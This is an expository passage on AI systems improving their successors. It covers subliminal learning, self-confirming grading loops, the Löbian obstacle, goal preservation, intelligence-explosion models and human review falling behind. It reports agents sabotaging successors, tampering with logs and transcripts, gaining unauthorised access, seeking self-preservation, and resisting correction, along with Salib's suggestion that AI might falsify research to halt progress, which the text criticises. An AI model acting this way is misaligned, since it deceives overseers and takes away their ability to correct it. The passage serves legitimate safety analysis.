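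The effect is inconsistent. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models with the original method, and none for a more complex idea such as "AI is superior to humans". However, *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that also process images. Nobody has shown how much it matters in a company's training, where the data are far more varied.

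The shared-base condition is the important one for self-improvement. A successor meets it if it starts from its predecessor's weights or from the same base. A model trained from scratch probably does not, although Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different bases.

Reading the data offers little defence, because a list of numbers contains no mention of owls or cheating. Screening is more likely to work against phantom transfer, a related effect in which a preference spreads through ordinary written answers. Follow-up work found that those answers keep faint traces of the preference, which people and model judges can often identify. But Anthropic researchers reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

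### Loops that confirm their own mistakes

A model can also pass a flaw to its next version by grading its own work. Suppose the bank's agent misinterprets a rule about refunds. It writes both the refund code and the tests, and the code passes because both contain the same error. If the developers train the next version on code that passed, the training data will include the mistake.

A self-confirming loop, as Chen and colleagues call it, arises when the part that produces answers and the part that judges them share weights, so their errors coincide. This can happen without any attempt to game the judge. Pu and colleagues give as examples a task-writer and a solver that increasingly agreed on wrong answers, and model-written code reviews that became more favourable as the code got worse.

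Self-training can also reduce the evidence that would reveal a fault. Models that learn repeatedly from their own outputs tend to lose rare patterns first, so a diagnosis based on those outputs can miss failures that involve these patterns. Rare cases are often the ones that matter for safety.

A little outside checking may help a lot. In a study described in a survey by Chen and colleagues, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds, and the amount of real change fell by 55%. A single verification step in the third round got them making real changes again. According to the survey, nobody has established how little outside checking is enough.

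### A calculation over fifty generations

Small risks add up over a long line of successors. Suppose each generation keeps some safety property, such as leaving its own logs alone, with probability 0.99, provided that the generation before it had the property. The chance that it lasts through fifty generations is

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$$

Now add a check that catches and repairs nine failures in ten before the next generation begins. The chance of losing the property falls to one in a thousand per generation, and

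$$0.999^{50}\approx 0.95$$

The inputs are invented, so the table shows how much the answer changes with one of them, the quality of the check. The underlying failure rate stays at one in a hundred.

| Check | Failures that slip through per 1,000 generations | Chance of lasting fifty generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.61 |
| Catches nine in ten | 1 | 0.95 |
| Misses half of all failures entirely, catches nine in ten of the rest | 5.5 | 0.76 |
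| Catches one in three | 6.7 | 0.72 |
| Two independent checks, each catching nine in ten | 0.1 | 0.995 |
| Two checks that miss the same failures | 1 | 0.95 |

The calculation treats failures in different generations as independent, which may overstate the risk. If half of all lineages never fail and the other half have a 2% chance of failing in each generation, the average risk at the start is the same, but about 0.68 of lineages get through every generation without failing, because the failures are concentrated in the fragile designs.

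Independence matters more for the check. The figure of nine in ten has to hold for the failures that this lineage produces. A checker from the same family of models may do well on a standard set of faults but miss the ones it shares with the system under review. A second checker with the same blind spots will miss them too, even though the engineers can now report two passes. An unrelated checker can also miss faults. Pu and colleagues report that some exploits by research agents survived review by a panel of different models.

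Catching nine in ten is also optimistic by one real measure. A retrospective analysis in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* found that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. These bugs were hard to catch, since they had already got past the engineers, and software bugs differ from lost safety properties. But a check that caught only a third of such losses would leave the fifty-generation figure at 0.72.

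### Whether faults compound or get repaired

Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. This would be worse than a steady 1% risk. If the failure rate starts at 1% and grows by a twentieth each generation, an unchecked property has only about a 0.12 probability of lasting fifty generations.

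The same essay describes the opposite outcome. Later models might be aligned and capable enough to find solutions that people have missed, or wise enough to halt development if they cannot. The simple calculation leaves this out, because it treats a lost property as lost for good. If each generation loses the property with probability *f* and a generation that inherits the fault repairs it with probability *r*, the chance that a generation is sound settles at

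$$\frac{r}{r+f}$$

With *f* at 0.01 and *r* at 0.1, that is about 0.91, even without an outside check. But a fault then lasts ten generations on average, which is too long if the bank sends payments every night.

The experimental evidence that self-improvement can repair safety faults comes mainly from systems whose improvement loop measures those faults. In the one run that Pu and colleagues describe, the hyperagent that had learned to skip a security check kept the bad instruction on a clean benchmark but lost it on one that penalised the insecure code. Another system in their survey, ReSI, selects new versions for gains in both safety and usefulness, and it improved four models over one to three rounds. The agents in the misevolution study had no such pressure towards safety, and their safety declined.

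The reply is therefore strongest for visible faults such as insecure code. It is much weaker for a fault in a model's aims, since a successor that shares those aims may find nothing to repair, and a model that recognises tests may not show the fault during them. Task scores may not reveal it either. In experiments on covert sabotage, some agents damaged the successor they were training while still performing well on their assigned task. Another survey, which Pu and colleagues cite, finds that evidence of repair across successive systems is still limited. Anthropic concedes that people may be unable to build the tools that would reveal whether misalignment is growing or shrinking.

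## What theory says about agents that rewrite themselves

Passing a test only makes it more likely that a changed system is sound, while a proof could in principle establish this before the change takes effect. Much of the theory of self-rewriting agents grew out of the hope of finding such proofs. It mostly covers ideal agents, which follow an explicit goal perfectly and know what each change to themselves would do. The main questions are whether such an agent could know that a change is safe and which changes it would have reason to make.

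### A machine that needs a proof before each change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite helps. One part of the program deals with the outside world, using any ordinary learning method, while another part searches for proofs. The designers supply axioms, which are statements the program takes as true. These describe its hardware, its starting code, whatever people know about its surroundings, and its utility function, a formula that scores how well things go. The search has three steps:

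1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program for changing the code.
2. It looks for a proof that running the candidate now gives higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. If it finds one, the candidate runs. It may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the agent leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching, so that option already includes every better rewrite the search might find later. A proof that switching now is better therefore also shows that the agent would not do better by waiting. Schmidhuber proved that each change is the best available in this sense if the axioms are consistent.

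The machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove, which rules out most interesting ones. It might well prove that a new version of a subroutine runs twice as fast, but to prove that a new design would answer a bank's customers better, it would need axioms about the customers. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that proofs about the outside world depend on the probabilities the designers assumed at the start, so a wrong assumption can produce a valid proof of a bad change.

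The search is also too slow to be practical. It divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, and a program's share shrinks exponentially with its length. If the language has ten instructions and the right program is 20 instructions long, that program gets one part in $10^{20}$ of the time. Even if it needs only a single step, a computer that runs a billion steps a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach it. The machine could speed up its own search, but it would first have to find a proof for that change. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids the proof search by testing changes instead of proving that they help.

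### The Löbian obstacle

Even with unlimited computing power, an agent could still have trouble justifying trust in a successor that uses the same proof system. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) found that the most straightforward formal version of the following argument fails: the agent's own proofs are sound, the successor reasons in the same way, and therefore the successor's proofs are sound too. They named this problem the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

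Let *T* be a proof system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write $T \vdash \varphi$ when *T* proves the statement $\varphi$, and let $\Box\varphi$ be the statement, inside *T*, that *T* proves $\varphi$. Löb's theorem is then:

$$\text{If } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

So *T* can prove "if *T* proves this statement, the statement is true" only for statements that it proves anyway. For example, if *T* proved the quoted sentence for the statement 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1, which would make it useless. This limit is surprising, because the quoted sentence looks harmless for any statement.

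The proof of the theorem uses a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then $\varphi$". If *T* proved *L*, it would also prove that *T* proves *L*, and so it would prove $\varphi$. This argument can be formalized in *T*, so *T* proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves $\varphi$". Combined with the assumption that $\varphi$ is true if *T* proves it, this gives "if *T* proves *L*, then $\varphi$", which is equivalent to *L*. *T* therefore proves *L*, and so it proves $\varphi$.

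Now suppose the bank's agent is an ideal reasoner that acts only on proofs, and it considers building a better version of itself.

1. The agent may take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe. Building a successor counts as an action.
2. The successor will follow the same rule with the same *T*, but it will find proofs that the agent has not found.
3. The agent can prove that the successor will take an action only if *T* proves the action safe.
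4. To conclude that the action really is safe, the agent needs "if *T* proves this action safe, it is safe", and it needs this for every action the successor might take.
5. By Löb's theorem, *T* supplies that sentence only for actions that *T* already proves safe.

The agent therefore has no general way to prove that its successor is safe, even if it is. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". The agent can approve the successor only by checking every action the successor might take in advance, which defeats the purpose of building something better at finding proofs.

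### What the partial solutions give up

One way around the obstacle is to let each parent use a stronger proof system than its successor, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one sound. But each generation can then prove a little less than the one before. To have a line of fifty successors, the first agent would have to start fifty levels up, and the line would still end when the levels ran out.

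*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes another option, a successor that can think but not act. The parent then has to accept only particular conclusions, rather than vouch in advance for everything the successor might conclude. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits. The successor loses its autonomy, but overseers may not mind, since a laboratory where people approve each training run works in much the same way.

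*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead drops the assumption that agents always know whether they know something. Without it, Löb's theorem no longer follows. The agents hold beliefs on strong evidence, so their approval of a successor is no longer a guarantee.

Probabilistic reasoning may offer a better solution, because an agent can be 99% confident in its successor without claiming to have a proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, according to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025). However, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warned in a research agenda that many related paradoxes of self-reference also arise in early probabilistic logics. An agent would also still need some positive reason to trust its successor, even if the theorem did not apply.

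Demski and his co-authors say that a property "tiles" if agents that have it are not motivated to change it. Their simplest result concerns an agent that decides once, at the start, what it will do in every situation. If the agent's score depends only on its behaviour and not on the code behind it, any plan that involves self-modification has an equivalent plan that produces the same behaviour without it, so self-modification can never score higher. But this result doesn't address whether an agent can trust a later version of itself, because an agent that fixes every decision at the start never has to.

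Real agents decide as they go, so the result also needs the assumption that an agent's separate decisions do not work against each other. Those decisions can easily conflict when, for example, an agent must press a green or red button twice and cannot remember its first choice. Suppose it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red and miss the better prize. Demski and colleagues call their own assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and say that such theorems are far from giving significant practical advice.

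### Trusting a successor whose actions nobody can predict

MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduces work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself. The agent cannot predict in detail what the successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. This difficulty does not depend on Löb's theorem, and it means the agent has to judge the successor by general features of its design. Fallenstein and Soares call this Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own.

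People have done this on a small scale. The essay *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible games, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win. However, they had written the search themselves and chess defines winning exactly, and the developers of a large neural network have neither advantage. MIRI's agenda draws a similar contrast between checking that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement and checking an artificial general that has to run a whole war.

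The standard model of rational choice is little help because it evaluates a plan by working out what would happen at each step, including what the successor would do. Fallenstein and Soares therefore studied agents that use proofs, as the best formal model available, though they thought real agents were unlikely to base all their behaviour on proofs.

### Which agents would change their own goals

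An agent that could vouch for a successor would still have to choose the successor's goal. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to protect their goals. An agent judges its plans by its current goal. A later version with a different goal would probably do less to achieve the current one, so the agent has a reason to preserve its current goal, whatever it is.

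Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that the argument works for only one of three kinds of agent. They illustrate the difference with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it replace its own utility function. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent has ten games to play, its current utility function gives it a point for each win, and it expects to win six. The replacement would give it a point for every game regardless of the result, so it would stop trying and win only one.

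| Agent | How it scores the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have then | 6 | 10 | Changes the goal |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | By its present goal, allowing for how the changed agent would play | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

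In symbols, the realistic agent gives an action the value

$$Q=\mathbb{E}\left[u_{\text{now}}+\gamma V^{\pi_{\text{next}}}\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, $u_{\text{now}}$ is the immediate score under the present utility function, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later scores. The last term, $V^{\pi_{\text{next}}}$, is the later score, also under the present function, if the agent follows the policy that the action leaves in place. The ignorant agent uses its present policy in this term instead. The hedonistic agent replaces the present utility function with whatever function the action installs.

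The hedonistic agent is the most worrying, because once it has changed its goal it may care only about staying switched on to enjoy the result. The ignorant agent has no wish to change, but it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will make only changes that are harmless by its original goal, such as making itself faster. The earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) relied on a rule that the agent changes itself only for a definite gain. That rule also restrains an ignorant agent, but only if the agent never changes itself when changing and not changing seem equally good.

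The theorem does not rule out an agent tampering with its evidence. A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might still alter the program that reports who won.

### Why goal protection bears on correction

"Harmless" here means harmless to the agent's original goal. If the developers got that goal wrong, the same disposition works against them. Suppose the bank's agent scores itself by the number of payments it processes, currently 1,000 a day. The engineers want to retrain it to check for fraud, which would lower the number to 900. Under its current goal, the agent would count the 100 fewer payments a day as a loss but would not count the prevented fraud as a benefit, because the goal doesn't include fraud.

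Everitt and his co-authors conclude that a realistic agent would resist such a correction. They add that an agent designed to learn its goal gradually from people would prefer to change itself so that it stopped learning. They infer both conclusions from the theorem but did not prove them, since their model leaves out the possibility of someone else changing the agent. *The Veto Variable* (2026) goes further and argues that an agent has a formally derived reason to influence the people who set and enforce its goal whenever they stand in its way. How much that matters depends on whether the agent is able to influence them and what it would give up by doing so.

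An agent can also become harder to correct without having any reason to resist. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) draws on work by Wang and colleagues on self-changes that improve performance but weaken the conditions for later learning. Suppose engineers show the bank's agent twenty refunds it handled badly. An agent with limited capacity has to find a general rule that covers them, but one that has greatly enlarged itself might memorise the twenty cases and handle other refunds as before. Very large networks often generalise well despite their capacity, so this is more a possibility to test for than a prediction.

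### Salib's case that AI would decline to improve itself

An agent that protects its goals perhaps should not build a successor if it cannot be sure the successor would share them. Salib makes this argument about AI trained by current methods. A smarter AI with different goals threatens its less capable maker, whether a person or a machine.

If an AI that makes paper clips gives its successor the same goal, and that goal counts only the clips each system makes itself, the two will compete for steel. Linking both systems to a single shared score does not guarantee that they will share a goal, because training can instil a goal that merely correlated with the score. Salib cites an AI that its trainers rewarded for opening chests, but that learned to collect keys and kept collecting them when there were far more keys than chests. Similarly, an AI that has come to value bending metal might produce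 a successor that values casting it. The AI could not easily prevent this, because its own goals are scattered across its weights in a form that nobody knows how to read.

Whether an AI would refrain from self-improvement then depends on the order in which it gains the abilities to improve itself, recognise the risk in doing so, and align a successor with its own goals. The table gives Salib's first estimate of the danger to people in each case.

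| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk recognition, alignment | Improves until it recognises the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, risk recognition | Improves without a pause | High |
| Risk recognition, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Risk recognition, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
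| Alignment, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib thinks AIs will most likely learn to recognise the risk of self-improvement first, then to improve themselves, and then to align the improved systems, because easier abilities usually come first. To recognise the risk, an AI needs to understand only that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also needs expertise in machine learning. Alignment should come last because few of the possible capable AIs would share their maker's goals. If alignment turned out to be easier than improvement, people would probably manage it soon too, so Salib thinks the orders marked "high" would be less dangerous than they look. Salib therefore predicts that AI will plateau at roughly human ability, and that people would have a fair chance of solving alignment first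 during that time.

The ranking is plausible, but a model can recognise a risk without acting on it. GPT-4 could already explain the argument in 2024, but that is little evidence of what a model would do if asked to help train its replacement.

The AI also has little choice when a company orders the improvement. Salib limits the prediction to a world in which the AIs "have any say", and warns that people could waste the pause by pushing AI past human ability themselves, perhaps by running millions of cooperating copies. In a footnote, Salib says the argument does not apply to narrow systems that people use to improve AI and that do not understand their own situation, though Salib calls these systems a serious danger.

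Claude already leads some of Anthropic's research, while alignment remains unsolved. In the order of events Salib considers most likely, an AI free to choose would begin to hold back from improving itself at roughly this point. The research has continued, but this does not refute Salib's argument, because people are directing the work. Their direction also means that the argument gives little reason to expect a plateau in a laboratory.

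An AI inside a company could still refuse or interfere. Salib suggests that capable systems might corrupt research data, add bugs or produce false results to stop people from building something more powerful, and that this might even protect people from their own choices. But a research agent that secretly falsifies results is already a failure of oversight, whatever it is trying to prevent. An open refusal would be far more useful to an overseer. The systems would also have to restrain one another, which Salib thinks they might do by revealing their code. The code might not reveal much if a network's goals are as hard to read as the rest of the argument requires.

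### From ideal agents to trained networks

The Gödel machine, the Löbian obstacle, the tiling results and the theorem about realistic agents all concern ideal agents. Pu and colleagues describe the formal results on goal preservation as conditional. They consider it an open question whether safety requirements persist when improvement procedures built on language models revise themselves over many rounds. Salib does start from trained networks, but he treats them as rational planners.

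Current language models differ greatly from the agents in this theory. A language model has no explicit utility function, and it cannot predict exactly how a round of training would change it. Everitt and his co-authors assumed that their agents knew the effects of every self-modification. They also did not count ordinary learning as self-modification, because an agent that learns by a fixed rule is still following a single policy. Much of the self-training that companies do therefore falls outside their theorem.

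Löb's theorem still limits any system that has to certify its successors by proof alone, but today's models do not choose their actions that way. The comparison between the three agents is more useful because it directs attention to how a change is evaluated and whether that evaluation anticipates the effects. The coding agent whose saved strategies made it refuse fewer harmful requests behaved much like the ignorant agent, since nothing in its loop took account of that effect. The search that removed the logging behind its own safety detector resembled the chess agent that tampers with the scoreboard. More capable systems may come closer to the realistic agent as they get better at predicting how a change would affect them. Everitt and his colleagues suggest that intelligence may approach perfect rationality as it grows. This is a reasonable guess, but training might also produce a system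 with several conflicting goals, which the theorem would not describe.

Experiments on self-preservation give some idea of how far trained models already behave this way, although protecting oneself is not quite the same as protecting a goal. *SurvAIval* (2026) put AI agents with tools into scenarios that gave them reasons to preserve themselves. With all eight kinds of pressure set high, they did so in 30% of runs. They cited their own fate in 10% of all runs and the task in 12%. The researchers also compared pairs of scenarios that differed only in who stood to lose from a decision. Two pairs produced more self-preservation when the agent stood to lose. In the others, a loss to other people also raised it, and agents protected an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves. Much of this behaviour therefore does not look like an agent guarding its own existence. The motive matters to engineers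 because an agent protecting its task may accept a replacement that will finish the job, while one protecting itself will not.

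## Why improvement could outpace human review

When a company uses AI to build successors, its staff need to check each version before the next one arrives. Whether they can do so depends on how fast AI improves and how fast people can review the results.

### A model of the feedback

Let *A* be the quality of AI software, which doubles when, for example, a company can do the same AI work with half the computing. Let *S* be the research effort that goes into improving it. Economists who study innovation often write the growth rate of *A* as

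$$g = c\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here *c* is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If λ and β both equal 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, while doubling the quality of the software halves it. Researchers would then have to double their effort each time *A* doubles to keep the growth rate constant.

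While people do the research, the company has to hire more of them to get that effort. Once AI does all of it, each improvement supplies some of the effort for the next, because software that needs half the computing lets the company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. *S* is then a constant *k* times *A*, and

$$g = c\,k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, holds steady if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. The table shows one case where λ is greater and one where it is smaller. In both, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

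| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.80, β = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 76% | 115% |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 5.2 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 13.6 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 75 months |

The first column comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI. The second column is an invented, slower case. In the first case, growth is more than ten times its original rate after 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The slower case takes more than six years to reach the same point. Both cases end with nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, so overseers could fall behind even without an intelligence explosion.

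### GovAI's case for an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues argue that automated research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI agent produces about 500,000 on a research task lasting up to eight hours. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower. Today's leading companies employ thousands. They also assume that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

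Whether this workforce would keep speeding up depends on the ratio *r* = λ/β. If research effort and software quality both grow steadily, *r* is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of effort. The paper relies on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The three 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last is entirely above 1.

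The data behind these figures are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each field, which is a rough guide to work inside secretive companies. Computing power also grew quickly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and scaffolds, and including them would raise *r*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the measured progress may come from better data, or from a few methods that help mainly at large scale.

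The value of 1.40 for λ is a little suspicious. In the standard theory λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The higher figure may reflect growth in computing. If λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same, β would be about 0.72, and a tenfold speed-up would still take only about 23 months, instead of 17.

The equation also breaks down after about 19 months, when it predicts infinite software quality. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so even an endless series of doublings would be complete by then. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result depends on treating the feedback as continuous. In practice, developers have to make an improvement, train or modify a system, and put it to work before that system can help with the next improvement. Ord calls the length of this loop the generation time and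 proves that, however large the gain from each round, growth cannot become infinite unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

Ord thinks that in a more plausible explosion, growth would speed up while AI removes human delays from the loop, settle at a fast but steady rate when the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off. The ninth doubling in the faster case takes about 16 days, but a large training run can take three months or more, so to get that far, developers would need improvements that don't require training a new model from scratch. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, from which overseers would also learn how long they have to review each round.

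### Compute, experiments and manual work

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a larger AI workforce doesn't automatically bring more of it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and fitted two models, which gave opposite answers. The models differ on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. If small experiments remain informative, AI researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments.

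In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so better methods can evidently achieve a great deal without much larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and finding better methods still takes experiments that use compute.

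Work that AI cannot yet do sets another limit. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster:

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Suppose building a model takes 100 days, and AI takes over 90% of the work and does it ten times faster. The automated part now takes 9 days and the manual part still takes 10, so the whole job takes 19 days, about 5.3 times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 10 days. If AI took over 99% of the work at the same tenfold speed, the whole job would be about 9.2 times faster.

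The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineering at AI companies 1.6 times faster but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster, because progress also depends on other labour, experiments, training compute and data.

The same reasoning works backwards. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the pace of progress at the company had roughly doubled. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much research labour would have to speed up to produce that result. Because training compute also contributes to progress, better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding those methods, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy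 ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the current speed-up in labour is about ten times.

Amdahl's law implies that human review takes up a larger share of a project's time as the rest of the work speeds up. If a 100-day project includes 10 days of review and the other 90 days of work are cut to 9, review goes from a tenth of the schedule to more than half. The reviewers are doing the same work as before, but they are now the main cause of delay. Dropping review would shorten the project from 19 days to 9, which gives a company racing its competitors a reason to do so.

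### How review falls behind

Suppose a laboratory's engineers check all 100 code changes that the laboratory makes each week. AI then raises output eightfold, to 800 changes, while hiring and better tools double what the engineers can check, to 200. The share they check falls to

$$\frac{2}{8}=\frac{1}{4}$$

According to *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), Anthropic reports that its engineers write about eight times as much code as before, but not that they are eight times as productive.

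Fast progress leads to lost oversight only if review fails to keep up. If output doubles every six months and review capacity doubles every eighteen months, the share of output that engineers can check falls from all of it to a quarter in a year and a half, and to a sixteenth in three years. If both double every six months, the engineers can still check everything.

Oversight can also fail without an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Chan and colleagues also warn that as people do less of the research, they may lose the expertise to spot problems in it, so review capacity could shrink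 while output grows.

The risk from unchecked changes depends partly on how the engineers choose which changes to check. If they check a random quarter of the changes and always recognise a fault when they see one, they have a 25% chance of catching a single harmful change. If the same fault appears in ten changes, they have a 94% chance of catching it at least once. Random checks are therefore much better at finding repeated faults than isolated ones. Engineers can do better by concentrating on the riskiest changes, if they or an AI they trust can identify them.

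Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing both how much of a lab's research AI performs and how well people oversee the lab's AI agents. It would be hard to tell from either measure alone whether human review is keeping up.

### EleutherAI's model of the race

Using AI to expand review helps only if the AI reviewers cooperate. In 2026 the research group EleutherAI built a mathematical model of this dependence. It divides the AI work that goes into building the next generation of AI into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct future systems, while uncooperative work makes this harder. Each pool tends to produce more of itself. Cooperative work can also produce uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage.

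A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the pools interact. Of 100 units of AI work, five are uncooperative and reproduce themselves, and mistakes in the other 95 add four more. The problem grows if developers catch and fix a third of these nine, leaving six, and shrinks if they fix half, leaving 4.5. In the full model, the fraction they can fix also changes over time. That fraction rises as people and cooperative AI build better monitoring, and falls as uncooperative AI finds ways around that monitoring and growing complexity makes problems harder to see, even when nothing is trying to hide them.

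Under EleutherAI's central estimates, uncooperative work starts at 5% of the total and eventually settles at about 25%. It passes 10%, which the group somewhat arbitrarily treats as the start of high risk, roughly 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to AI development as people do. Either monitoring about three times as much or fixing known problems about six times as fast would keep it below 10%. Faster fixing alone cannot bring it below about 8%, because developers cannot fix problems they have not found.

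Observed misbehaviour gives some warning of a bad outcome. EleutherAI ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, and 35% of the runs ended well. That share rose to 60% among runs where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI's contribution matched people's. But every run that ended well had a counterpart that ended badly, and observed misbehaviour in the two stayed within two percentage points, so a low level of it could not prove that things were going well.

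The 25% figure is a weak forecast because the model treats all of today's misbehaviour as if it could spread to later systems, which EleutherAI acknowledges is not true now. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up at around 1.5%. The group expects more misbehaviour to spread this way in future, but nobody has measured how much does.

In this model, faster AI development shortens the course of events but doesn't change the outcome, because monitoring and the replacement of old systems speed up too. This supports the distinction between fast progress and lost oversight, but it assumes that monitoring and replacement keep pace with development, which is much of what overseers would need to achieve. If fixes have to wait for human decisions, the same course of events is more dangerous when it takes two years than when it takes ten.

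### What researchers expect

Field interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities, and 20 of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen worried that it would amplify other dangers, and 17 that AI would advance faster than institutions could understand and respond to it. Yet 16 expressed doubt at some point about whether improvements would compound. So at least 11 must have both ranked the risk highly and expressed this doubt, which makes sense if human review can fall behind even without a runaway process.

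The sample is small, and since the interviews AI has already passed some of the milestones the researchers named. Of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed what companies would do with models capable of AI research, only four expected a public release, which is a reason to expect weaker outside review.

Forecasts of when AI could take over the work differ widely. Chan and colleagues extrapolate recent trends to suggest that by mid-2028 AI could handle research projects that last months. Cotra calculates that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

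In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate hosted by Patel (2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which would leave people about fourteen years to expand their capacity for review. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, which would leave them about one year.

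## How much AI now speeds up its own development

Erdil and Kokotajlo both extrapolate from the current state of AI development, and the best measurement of it comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

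METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and usually an answer that a computer can check. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews with staff, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

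The public case for this estimate is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI produces by combining scores on many benchmarks into a single number. Anthropic keeps its own version. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

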